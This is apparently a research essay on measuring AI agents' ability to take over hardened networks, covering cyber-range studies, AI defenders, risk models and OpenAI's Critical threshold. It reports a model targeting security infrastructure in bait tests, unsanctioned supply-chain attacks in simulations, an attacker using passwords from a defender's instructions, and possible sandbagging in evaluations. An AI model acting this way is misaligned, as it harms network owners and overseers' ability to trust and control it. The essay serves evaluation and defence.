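The two models performed almost equally well on the short network-attack tasks, but on Zero Energy one succeeded in every attempt and the other in none. The short tasks were too easy to show this difference, since a model that already scores 94% leaves its successor only six points to gain. This supports AISI's prediction in April that easy ranges would stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

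It doesn't follow that hardening created the gap. Length alone could have done it. Suppose an attack consists of 50 separate problems, and the agent must solve them all. Let Sol solve each one 94% of the time, as it did on the short tasks, and let GPT-6 Astra solve each one 99.5% of the time, an invented figure that would round to 100%. Their chances of finishing are

$$0.94^{50} \approx 5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.995^{50} \approx 78\%.$$

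A difference of five or six points on each problem becomes a difference of more than 70 points on the whole attack, even though none of the problems is harder than Irregular's. Real agents can retry a failed step, which shrinks the effect. Still, the two models' scores differed by 32 points on CyScenarioBench, which uses long scenarios, far more than on any of the short tasks.

The evasion tasks are an exception. Both models solved about half of them, so the newer one, GPT-6 Astra, had room to improve, but evasion was the one skill in the table on which it hardly did. A test separates two models only if it requires an ability in which they differ, so Irregular would apparently have learned nothing new about this pair by making the target harder to evade. This is awkward for anyone adding security software to a range, because the software would test evasion.

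## Adding endpoint protection and active defenders

The agents on Zero Energy could set off any number of alerts without a response, because no security team was watching. In a monitored network, every scan, failed login and attempt to read LSASS's memory gives defenders a chance to remove the agent. Defender response is therefore a second experimental variable, and it can change how much hardening helps.

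### Hardening with and without a response

Hardening removes routes, while response adds a risk that each noisy attempt to find another route will end the run. As an invented example, suppose that an agent always reaches the domain eventually when no one responds, but takes two noisy steps at level 0 and 20 at level 3, where it has to search for the weak service account. If each noisy step independently has a 10% chance of bringing a response that ends the run, an agent that needs $k$ of them succeeds with probability $0.9^k$.

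| | Nobody responds | Someone responds |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, two noisy steps | 100% | 81% |
| Level 3, 20 noisy steps | 100% | 12% |

The hardening lowers the agent's success rate by 69 percentage points when someone responds, but seems to have no effect when nobody does. Ten runs in each of the four cells would probably reveal an interaction this large, and an existing factorial design can include response as another on/off factor. Because the effect of hardening can depend on response, the estimate that Zero Energy's controls lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate by at most about 26 points applies only to a network where nobody responds.

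Response does not always make hardening more valuable. If each noisy step had a 90% chance of ending the run, the agent would succeed only 1% of the time at level 0, so hardening could prevent very few additional successes. Hardening can also push an agent onto a quieter route. At level 0, the agent reads LSASS's memory on two machines, an action many security products watch for. At level 3, it can guess the service account's password on its own machine, where no sensor records the guesses. The Five Eyes agencies expect tiering to force intruders into riskier techniques. That may be true on average, but experimenters should check by counting the alerts at each level.

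RAND recommended testing against active defenders after its older challenges became too easy. In its first study, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they had. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, later solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. RAND concluded that such challenges may be close to the limit of what they can measure. It also recommended adding defenders because AI may help them too, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. RAND accepts that tests with defenders cost much more, are harder to build, and depend on the defenders' skill. Skill is the biggest problem when comparing hardening levels, because a better defender at level 3 would make the level 3 controls look more effective than they are.

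### AI defenders that closed the network first

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared the results of an attacking agent using Claude Opus 4.6 with and without an AI defender. They first tested the attacker on commercial practice labs from Hack The Box, which do not allow custom defenders. They then added defenders to two networks built with MHBench and to two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics.

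On MHBench, the attacker scored by collecting flags hidden on the target machines. The paper reports that the attacker's score fell from 100% to 0% on networks of 6 and 30 machines, but the results support that only for the smaller network, where the attacker found all six flags without a defender and none against the most effective defenders. On the larger network, it found 20 of 30 flags without a defender, so the score fell from 67% to 0%.

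The zeros occurred only when defenders controlled every machine, either with one defender on each or with a single defender in charge of all of them. These defenders set the machines' firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server on the larger network unreachable. They finished their initial hardening within 3 to 15 minutes, whereas an attacker facing no defenders needed more than 20 minutes to get its first flag on either network. The network was therefore closed before detection could matter. The results section mentions no check that customers or employees could still use the servers. Frydman and colleagues rejected any defence that broke the network's connections, so they would probably have rejected these.

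A defender on a single machine achieved little. The attacker still found four of the six flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 of the 30 on the larger one. The paper reports that one of these defenders prevented 40% of the flags, but that figure includes ten that the attacker also missed with no defender. The attacker found 20 flags in the undefended run and 18 against this defender. The abstract says defenders cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%, a range that excludes all the single-machine results.

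### An enterprise range and a military range

The CYBER RANGES exercises come closer to testing response, because the defenders also watched for the attacker and tried to expel it. The enterprise range has about 20 machines, with default passwords on some firewalls and monitoring tools. The military range has about 15 machines, split between two organizations with separate forests, and its outer machines had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. In each exercise, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network and administrators' passwords.

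Without a defender, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it found on the enterprise range in 4 hours 11 minutes. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over six in 12 hours 9 minutes and still gained control of the domain. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as a 45% fall in compromised machines and a threefold delay, but they compare one defended run with the better of two undefended runs. The other undefended run also ended with six machines compromised, after some workstations crashed.

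The monitoring system on this range gave the attacker an additional route to the domain. The defender had changed every domain password but left the monitoring tools on their factory passwords, and the tools' logs recorded the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker read a new administrator password in those logs and used it to take over the domain. A test with the monitoring switched off could easily have missed this route.

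With no defender on the military range, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take both forests. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took no machines in just under seven hours. The defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, the clearest case of successful response in any of these experiments. But the defender had also added 17 firewall rules before the attacker started, so it is impossible to tell how much the response contributed. The runs also differed in length. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three machines, so over comparable times the difference is roughly three machines versus none, based on one run per condition.

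On the same range, the alias2-mini defender was close to a placebo because it put its blocking rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. The attacker still took nothing in 4 hours 39 minutes. The authors credit the protections already in the range, which surely slowed the attacker but had not stopped it when it had 48 hours. A run of less than five hours was probably too short to show what any defender added.

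*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more experiments on the same two ranges. The attacker used five personas, each modelled on a known state-linked hacking group, and each persona ran once against each defender model on each range. The attacker had about five and a half hours. It took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten enterprise runs. On the military range it took over none in nine runs, and in the tenth it took over two after the defender's session had ended.

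Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. Their experiment cannot separate layout from hardening, because the enterprise range had weak preset passwords as well as a more open layout. The experiment also had no undefended runs and took its baseline from the earlier paper. They argue that longer runs would have changed nothing, since the attackers on the military range had started to repeat themselves. But the earlier attacker needed 48 hours on that range, which is a good reason to doubt this.

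Fast detection did not predict a good result. In one enterprise run, the defender detected the attacker after about eight minutes and still lost all 12 machines. According to the paper, the most effective step was changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack, which is hardening rather than response. The defenders chose whether to take that step, so those that did may also have done other things better. An experimenter could test the claim by changing those passwords on half the networks before any defender starts.

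The two defenders in these experiments are fairly well matched for comparison, because each persona faced both. On the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 4.6 machines and alias2-mini lost 9.8, and alias2-mini did worse against all five personas. If the two were equally good, one of them would do worse against all five about one time in 16. This is suggestive evidence for RAND's point that results depend on the defender's skill.

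### Endpoint protection with nobody responding

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested five models in a live Active Directory network with endpoint protection. The agent followed an expert's plan in one mode, wrote its own plan in another, and in the third also had to explore the network without help. With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine tasks in the simpler of two scenarios.

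The first task in that plan was to switch off the protection on the machine where the agent started, and the last was to switch it back on. The agent therefore had to disable the protection before carrying out the rest of the attack with it off. The researchers never ran the same tasks without the protection. They traced most failures to badly formed commands, unstable connections and mistakes with passwords, so protection may not have been the main difficulty even where it was on. They also report the best of several runs for each model, which suggests what is possible but not how often it happens.

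In a company, the loss of protection on a workstation should trigger a serious alert on its own. An experimenter can record this loss by having each sensor report regularly to a separate machine and treating a missed report as an alert. Mamun and colleagues included no defender and left it to later work to determine how visible their agents were.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence about what an agent does when protection stays on. It tested six combinations of model and agent software, first on breaking into web applications and then on spreading through eight internal networks with 156 machines in total. Some of the networks had antivirus software, some had honeypots (fake services that legitimate users have no reason to touch), and some had an AI program that reacted to suspicious activity. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software did best, completing an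 average of 31.7% of the internal-network tasks over three runs.

When antivirus software removed an agent's malicious file, agents could alter the file and regain access. They were much worse at avoiding detection, and repeatedly touched honeypots and left warnings in the logs. If no one responds, blocking may delay a capable agent by only a few minutes, but each blocked attempt gives a response team another warning. Irregular's models passed only about half of its evasion tasks, so a good product should produce many such warnings.

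Liu and colleagues' results cannot show how much the defences lowered the success rate, because each network had its own layout and weaknesses, and the paper describes no undefended copy of a defended network. The paper also excludes attacks on Windows domains, so it does not test password randomization, credential protection or tiering.

| Study | Undefended control | Hardening held constant | Runs per condition | Authors sell the defence |
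|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Yes | No, the defenders changed it | Mostly one | Yes, some work for the maker of alias2-mini |
| Balassone and colleagues | No, only the earlier paper's | No, the defenders changed it and the ranges differed | One | Yes, some work for the maker of alias2-mini |
| Mamun and colleagues | No | No defended and undefended pair to compare | Several, with only the best reported | None apparent; government and university researchers |
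| Liu and colleagues | None described | No, each network was different | Three | None apparent; university researchers |

The researchers' commercial ties deserve some weight but are not decisive. Balassone and colleagues declare no competing interests, although several of them work for Alias Robotics, and their results do little to promote alias2-mini. CYBER RANGES, which employs one of them and several of the earlier paper's authors, sells the kind of exercise that the earlier paper proposes to improve. The missing controls and single runs would be equally serious flaws if the researchers had no commercial ties.

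A better matched design exists for decoys on websites. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes 540 defended runs on 15 tasks with four attacking models. Each attacker made three runs per task against each interactive defence, with the same prompt, tools, limit of 200 tool calls and stopping rule, and the comparison includes the undefended success rate. All the interactive defences used the same decoy entrance, so differences between them came from what happened after the agent entered it. The scoring would not suit a hardening comparison because, as in Singer and colleagues' test, one success in a set of runs is enough. A defence that cut success from 80% to 50% per run would lower the score over three runs only from 99% to 88%.

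### Choosing who or what responds

Alert-only monitoring is the simplest setting and treats every level identically, but it gives the agent no reason to be careful. Automatic blocking gives it one, but the software then needs the same version, settings and detection rules at every level. Vendors may update those rules every day, so the experimenter should freeze them or run the levels in random order. Some products also analyze suspicious files in the vendor's cloud, so they will protect less well on a test range without internet access.

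A fixed rule, such as disconnecting a machine from the network 30 minutes after its first serious alert, is a middle option between automatic blocking and a defender who uses judgment. Real security teams don't respond this mechanically, but another laboratory can reproduce the rule exactly, and the same alert triggers the same response at hardening levels 0 and 3.

An AI responder can work through a 40-hour run without a break and start the next run with no memory of the last. However, its decisions vary, as the attacker's do, so the experimenter needs enough runs to average over the variation in both. The responder also needs its own machine. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a computer that both used, and it bypassed the defences with administrators' passwords contained in those instructions.

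Most importantly, a responder must not change the hardening level before an attack begins. If it can rewrite every firewall in the first three minutes, a network that starts at level 0 will not remain at level 0. The experimenter can remove the responder's head start, let it act only after an alert, and limit it to a short list of actions such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or suspending an account. The experimenter should also report how long the simulated users were unable to work, because a responder can stop nearly every attack by disconnecting the whole company at the first alert.

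Responders need the same information at every level. The US National Academies say defenders may have a structural advantage because they can learn more about their own systems than an attacker easily can. Giving a responder a network map at level 3 but not at level 0 would therefore distort the comparison. But information alone is not enough. On the enterprise range, alias2-mini had the map and the passwords and detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, but it still lost 11 machines after locking itself out.

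None of the four studies used human defenders, who are the most realistic choice but the hardest to keep comparable across conditions. People learn the network, get tired, and become suspicious if every shift contains an attack. One remedy is to have each analyst work under every condition, with the order varied between analysts, and to include shifts with only ordinary user activity.

| Analyst | First shift | Second shift | Third shift | Fourth shift |
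|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack, level 0 | Attack, level 3 | Quiet, level 3 | Quiet, level 0 |
| 2 | Attack, level 3 | Quiet, level 0 | Attack, level 0 | Quiet, level 3 |
| 3 | Quiet, level 0 | Quiet, level 3 | Attack, level 3 | Attack, level 0 |
| 4 | Quiet, level 3 | Attack, level 0 | Quiet, level 0 | Attack, level 3 |

Each condition appears once in every column and follows every other condition exactly once, so practice and fatigue affect both levels about equally. Twelve analysts, in three groups of four, would provide 12 attacks at each level. They should all have the same written instructions and tools, and nobody should tell them which level they are watching. Each analyst's two attacks should take place on separately built base networks, or the second attack will be easier to recognize. The quiet shifts show how often an analyst disconnects an innocent user.

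Long attacks are a problem for this plan, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted nearly two working days. Having defenders work in shifts with written handovers would be realistic but expensive. A cheaper method is to record the alerts from finished runs and show them to analysts, who say when they would have acted and how. Many analysts can then judge the same attack, which separates differences in their skill from differences between runs. Because the recorded attacker cannot react to their decisions, this method measures how well analysts recognize an attack better than it measures how well they respond to one.

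The experimenter should also let a live run continue after the responder believes the attack is over. RAND saw one AI model exploit progress that another model had left on a target, and warns that agents may take advantage of partly resolved incidents. A response that cuts off the agent but leaves its new account in place may only delay the next takeover.

### Scoring alerts when nobody acts

Alert-only runs can still provide a rough estimate of what a response would have achieved. Let $A$ be the time of the first serious alert, $T$ the time of the takeover, and $r$ the delay before a hypothetical team expels the agent. The agent beats that team if

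$$T \le A + r.$$

The experimenter can calculate the share of runs that meet this condition for any delay without new runs. If the agent succeeds without triggering a serious alert, the run counts as a win for it at every delay. In this invented example, the agent takes over the domain in every run if nobody responds.

| Time from alert to expulsion | Agent wins at level 0 | Agent wins at level 3 | Effect of hardening |
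|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 4 hours | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 24 hours | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| No response | 100% | 100% | None |

Hardening matters most here for the team that responds in four hours. The 30-minute team stops most attacks even at level 0, and the 24-hour team is usually too late at either level. Such a table is more useful to a company than a count of alerts because the company can look up the results for its own response time.

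The experimenter has to define a serious alert before the trials, using the quiet runs. If ordinary users set off the same alert 50 times a day, a real team would probably not act on its first appearance. Requiring two different alerts from one machine might remove most false alarms, but it also delays $A$. The experimenter can report results for both a strict and a loose definition.

The estimate may understate the agent's ability, since the agent could have been quieter if alerts had consequences. It may also overstate the defenders' ability, because it assumes that a response always works. On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender first detected the attacker after about two hours and blocked its address, but the attacker copied the domain's password hashes about two and a half hours later. With a one-hour delay, the formula would have counted that run as a success for the defence.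 A few live runs with a real responder, at the lowest and highest hardening levels, would show how often such errors occur.

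## What results on hardened networks change in a risk assessment

A range result describes how one agent performed on one network, usually with the agent starting inside the network and nobody trying to remove it. A company deciding what to spend on security, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, needs to know how likely real organisations are to lose control of their networks. To estimate that likelihood from a range result, an assessor has to supply several numbers that ranges don't measure.

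### From a success rate to a risk

An intruder has to get into the network, take it over, and finish before the defenders expel it. For one attempt on a company at hardening level $\ell$, the chance of doing all of this is

$$R_\ell = a_\ell \times P(\ell) \times e_\ell.$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the chance of getting inside, $P(\ell)$ is the success rate from inside when nobody responds, and $e_\ell$ is the share of those takeovers that the agent would still complete against the company's defenders. Most ranges measure only $P(\ell)$. Two models took over Zero Energy in every completed run, and AISI gives a similar warning about that result, quoted by Mathur. A real attacker would also need initial access, would have to avoid or outpace any security team, and would be using models with safeguards and monitoring.

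Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets inside a network in 5% of attempts at any hardening level. Once inside, it takes over the network in 90% of runs at level 0 and 50% at level 3. It finishes before defenders respond in 40% of those takeovers at level 0 but only 20% at level 3, where it has to generate more detectable activity. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a risk per attempt of 1.8% at level 0 and 0.5% at level 3. Hardening therefore reduces the risk by nearly three quarters, whereas the takeover rates from the range alone would suggest a little under half.

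The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If a company faces 100 independent attempts in a year, its chance of losing the network at least once is about 84% at level 0 and 39% at level 3. A model's safeguards mainly reduce the number of attempts, by blocking help to some of the people who would otherwise attack.

There is better evidence about how intruders get in than about how often they succeed. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarizes the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. Password randomization, credential protection and tiering prevent none of these. The figures leave out failed attempts, so an assessor cannot calculate $a_\ell$ from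 them, but they support testing agents that start with an ordinary employee's account.

An agent can also cause harm without an outside attacker. OpenAI plans both for malicious people using a model and for the model itself taking unauthorized actions. An agent working inside its developer's network already has access, perhaps with valid credentials, so $a_\ell$ is 1 and the developer is responsible for hardening that network. Evidence about how often models would take unauthorized actions is mixed. In OpenAI's tests with bait targets, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of trials and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

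### Averaging over many organisations

A government or an insurer wants an average over organisations with different levels of hardening. The success rates in the following invented example are for an agent that is already inside the network and faces no response from defenders.

| Hardening | Share of organisations | Older model | Newer model | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 90% | 95% | 2.5 points |
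| Middle | 35% | 50% | 90% | 14 points |
| High | 15% | 10% | 60% | 7.5 points |
| Weighted average | | 64% | 88% | 24 points |

The better-hardened half of the organisations accounts for 21.5 of the 24 points. An evaluator who tested both models only on a weak network would see success rise from 90% to 95% and might reasonably report that little had changed.

The newer model also changes which improvements are worth making. Moving a company from low to middle hardening cuts the agent's success rate by 40 points with the older model but by only five with the newer one. Most of the benefit against the newer model comes from going on to the high level. A security manager who planned a two-year programme around the older model's results would spend the first year on a step that now makes little difference.

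Counting every organisation equally may be wrong, because some have more to lose than others. Suppose the low, middle and high groups hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the value at stake. The value-weighted average then doubles, from 38% for the older model to 76% for the newer one. But companies with poor internal hardening probably also have weak outer defences. If an attacker gets into 20% of the low group, 10% of the middle group and 5% of the high group, the share of all attempts that end in a takeover rises only from 10.8% to 13.1%. This is an increase of about a fifth, compared with more than a third in the table, because the attacker seldom gets into the networks where the newer model gains most. The assessor should therefore multiply the factors within each group before averaging. Multiplying the two overall averages would give 9.1% for the older model instead of 10.8%.

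### What is known about real hardening

The shares in the first column are the weakest part of any such estimate. The NCSC's public statements describe a general lack of protection. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of technical debt and a failure to put even basic protections in place, according to ITPro, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports. These are informed judgements from people who see many networks, though largely because something has gone wrong, and they include no figures for the share of organisations that randomize local passwords, protect credentials or enforce tiering.

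Default settings give a little indirect evidence of which defenses companies have. Credential protection should spread as companies replace old machines, because newer versions of Windows turn on Credential Guard by default where the hardware allows it. Tiering won't spread this way, because it requires administrators to change how they work. It is a fair guess that most companies have credential protection but lack tiering, though this evidence is too weak to establish that.

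An auditor could inexpensively get better data on how many organisations are highly hardened by running the read-only parts of the manipulation checks at 100 randomly chosen organisations. This would be more reliable than a questionnaire because a control can be configured and still not work. If 15 of the 100 turned out to be highly hardened, the exact 95% interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 24%. Moving six points from the high group to the low group raises the older model's average from 64% to about 69%, so the remaining error would be tolerable. Uncertainty in the range results may be a larger problem. Five successes in ten runs at the middle level are consistent with a true rate between 19% and 81%, which alone could move the average by 11 points in either direction.

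Companies that volunteer for such an audit would probably have better hardened networks than companies that refuse, so an insurer or regulator that can require participation is better placed to run one than a university.

### When an attacker can try again

Hardening also makes each success more expensive. Suppose it lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 20% and raises the cost of a run from $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, to $400. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost per success is

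$$\frac{\$168}{0.6} = \$280 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\$400}{0.2} = \$2{,}000.$$

The controls made a successful attack seven times as expensive, but $2,000 is unlikely to deter someone who expects a large ransom. It may protect a small business from which an attacker could steal only $1,500. Meserole (2026) heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole argues that as automation spreads, thinly defended organisations that skilled attackers once ignored will become worth attacking. Hardening could make some of them unprofitable to attack again, at least until attacks become cheaper.

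Prices may fall quickly. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 a run, a model that succeeded only once in 200 attempts would cost $238 per success, less than the $280 above. No published test shows that DeepSeek V4-Pro can take over a hardened network even that often, but a very low success rate is no longer reassuring by itself. The real attacks that the NCSC has seen since September 2026 are consistent with this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency found the tools exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities. The changes were in the tools' speed, persistence and low cost.

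Failed attempts deter an attacker much more if somebody notices them. Let $p$ be the success rate of one attempt and $d$ the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Before hardening ($p$ = 60%) | After hardening ($p$ = 20%) |
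|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 63% | 22% |

If nobody is monitoring the network, the attacker gets in at either hardening level, and hardening only makes the attack more expensive. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts, hardening cuts the attacker's chance of getting in by more than half.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. A success rate of 20% could mean that the agent succeeds one time in five against every company, or that it always succeeds against the one company in five where somebody left a particular mistake and never against the others. In the first case, a company that faces ten attempts has an 89% chance of losing its network. In the second, repeated attempts add nothing, and four companies in five stay safe. The difference matters much less to an attacker who doesn't care which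 company falls, because he pays $2,000 per success either way. Telling the two cases apart requires tests on several separately built networks at the same hardening level, since runs on a single network can't distinguish them.

Attempts could also become more successful with repetition, because a real attacker would keep the agent's notes from earlier attempts. The trials wipe those notes between runs so that the runs are comparable.

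### Four patterns of results

The success rates in a graded comparison could follow several patterns, and each would lead to different decisions. The figures here are again invented.

| Pattern | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Gradual fall | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Cliff at one control | 90% | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Fall that vanishes, older model | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
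| Fall that vanishes, newer model | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

A flat result is bad news for anyone relying on the controls, but it is no reason to remove them, because human intruders and weaker models still use the routes they close. The company should first check whether the agent took longer or spent more at the higher levels. If it didn't, the company should probably spend next on closing the route the agent used at every level, or on responding faster. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury already favour speed, saying in a joint statement that firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences to keep pace with AI-driven attacks. A developer with a flat result can't argue that well-run companies are safe from its model, and a regulator that requires the three controls shouldn't expect the requirement to stop this agent.

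If an agent's success rate falls gradually as hardening increases, each control helps and none is decisive. A company can compare the cost of each hardening step with the percentage points it takes off the success rate. It should also account for repeated attempts, since at a 30% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 66% of the time. The developer should publish the rate at every hardening level, because a single average would mislead both a hospital with old equipment and a well-defended bank. The regulator has a reasonable case for a minimum hardening standard, and for a stricter one where a network takeover would endanger the public.

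A cliff, meaning a sharp drop in the agent's success when one control is added, would be the most useful result for a company with a small budget because it identifies the control to install first. The company would then depend on that control and have to check that it works on every machine, since a handful of exempt servers could undo most of the benefit. Testing the control without the earlier ones would show whether it accounts for the whole drop. A regulator could turn a cliff into an unusually good rule, because an inspector can verify one setting. Developers can start testing each new model at the hardening level just past the cliff, where a first success would be an early warning.

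When hardening a network reduces an agent's success, the reduction is hardest to plan for if it disappears with the next model. Zero Energy is the nearest real example. GPT-5.6 Sol failed there, and GPT-6 Astra, released later the same year, succeeded, but without a weaker copy of the network, nobody can say whether the controls stopped Sol. A company whose protection lasts only until the next model should use that time to improve detection and recovery. Developers have to repeat the comparison between weaker and hardened networks for each model instead of carrying over the old result. A regulator that accepts such results as evidence should give them an expiry date.

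It is uncertain how far ahead to set the expiry date. Meserole argued in June that cyber abilities had followed a long-standing trend and shouldn't have surprised anyone, which would make the lifetime of a hardening level roughly predictable. AISI's experience since then suggests otherwise. It raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and progress still outran them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying there is "currently no evidence" of a slowdown. It is therefore safer to set the expiry date months ahead rather than years.

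Telling these patterns apart takes many runs. Detecting each 20-point step in the gradual fall with the usual 80% power takes about 60 to 95 runs per level. With ten runs per level, a gradual fall can easily look like a cliff by chance, and a company could then spend its whole budget on one control.

### Thresholds that depend on the word "hardened"

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, beating hardened targets can move a model to the Critical cyber level, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, one level above the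 High rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol.

The level can be met by either of two conditions, one about exploiting unknown flaws in many systems and the other about novel end-to-end attacks, and both require the targets to be "hardened". Neither announcement defines the word. OpenAI's paraphrase of the threshold, which refers to "many well-protected systems", comes closest to defining it.

OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about individual products. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than Sol on this test with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of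 a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary user to full control of a hardened operating system.

These results fit the first condition well, although two hardened products is a small number to call "many". They don't include a takeover of a company network, but AISI provided evidence of one three months later. CursDeGuvernare ties that evidence's support for the Critical rating to the hypotheses, experiments and custom tools observed, so the support is at least as much about whether the attacks were novel as about whether the target was hardened.

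Irregular's negative verdict on "fully hardened targets" may rest partly on different facts from OpenAI's, since Irregular's browser attack ran with the sandbox off and OpenAI's attack got through the sandbox. But two evaluators could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a browser with its sandbox on, or a network without Credential Guard, counts as hardened.

A threshold that named a hardening level would remove that dispute, leaving evaluators to argue only about whether the model had met it. It might read, "starting from an ordinary employee's account, takes control of a level 3 domain in at least 10% of runs, with up to 200 million tokens per run." The same details would let readers compare thresholds from two developers, who may otherwise use the same word for very different networks.

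A precise definition lets a developer prepare for the exact network, or stop improving a model's measured score just below the threshold. A fixed hardening level also becomes outdated as attacks improve. Because the definition covers only Windows domains, it would miss a model that could shut down a power station by another route. It seems better to keep OpenAI's broad wording as a backstop and add measurable examples. Meeting any one of them would be enough to rate a model Critical, but a model could also be rated Critical without meeting any.

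### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear plants and railways have long needed safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to cyber attacks. Models were then still weak enough for the simplest argument, that the model cannot do serious harm even without safeguards.

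"Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument" starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target, which may range from a soft target to hardened national infrastructure. In the worked example, the model must be unable to raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in national infrastructure. Capture-the-flag challenges stand in for the real task, and the apprentice's score sets the threshold. This threshold is based on which human attacker the model can match, unlike OpenAI's Critical level, which is based on what the model can defeat.

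The template tests the easiest harmful scenarios first. If the model can't manage those, harder ones are unlikely to be a concern, which is the same inference evaluators can draw from failure on weak networks. The rest of the argument addresses objections, such as that the challenges might not resemble real attacks, that the evaluators might have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or that the model might have held back on purpose. Goemans and colleagues also admit that developers have an incentive to choose tasks on which their model does badly.

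That argument is no longer available for GPT-6 Astra. The model autonomously took over a network that specialists meant to keep it out of, whereas the 2024 paper treated autonomous attacks as speculative and left them to later research. A case for releasing such a model must rest on control, meaning safeguards that hold despite the model's ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% is too much to ignore because attackers can easily retry, but it is not the share of attacks that would succeed, since refusal is only one of several layers and a full intrusion takes thousands of successful requests.

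Inability arguments remain useful for smaller models, especially open-weight ones. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards, so inability may be the only argument available. A sound case would now need much more than the template required.

Testing should begin with an assumed breach at level 0. If the agent fails there often enough, the developer need not build harder networks. How many failures are enough depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, the agent has to fail 29 runs out of 29. For a rate below 1%, it has to fail 299 out of 299. At about $460 for a failed run of 200 million tokens, the illustrative price used earlier, the first claim costs around $13,000 to support and the second around $138,000. Even the stronger claim doesn't rule out a substantial risk, since an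 attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the agent succeeds at level 0 and fails at level 3, the developer can claim inability only for networks at least as hard as level 3. It then has to estimate how many organisations fall short of that level, and this estimate is where the poor data on real hardening matter most. It also has to explain what protects those organisations, and saying that they should have installed LAPS is not enough.

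The runs also need large budgets, the best available software around the model, and a review of transcripts for cheating and broken tools. For an open-weight model, the evaluators should test versions they have trained further for hacking, because others will do the same. The case should expire when better software appears, since that software can increase the model's abilities without any change to its weights.

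Goemans and colleagues note another weakness: they treat their claims as either true or false. They suggest assigning probabilities to the claims instead. Success rates at each hardening level, reported with uncertainty intervals, are a natural starting point for estimating those probabilities.

### The NCSC's reading in December 2026

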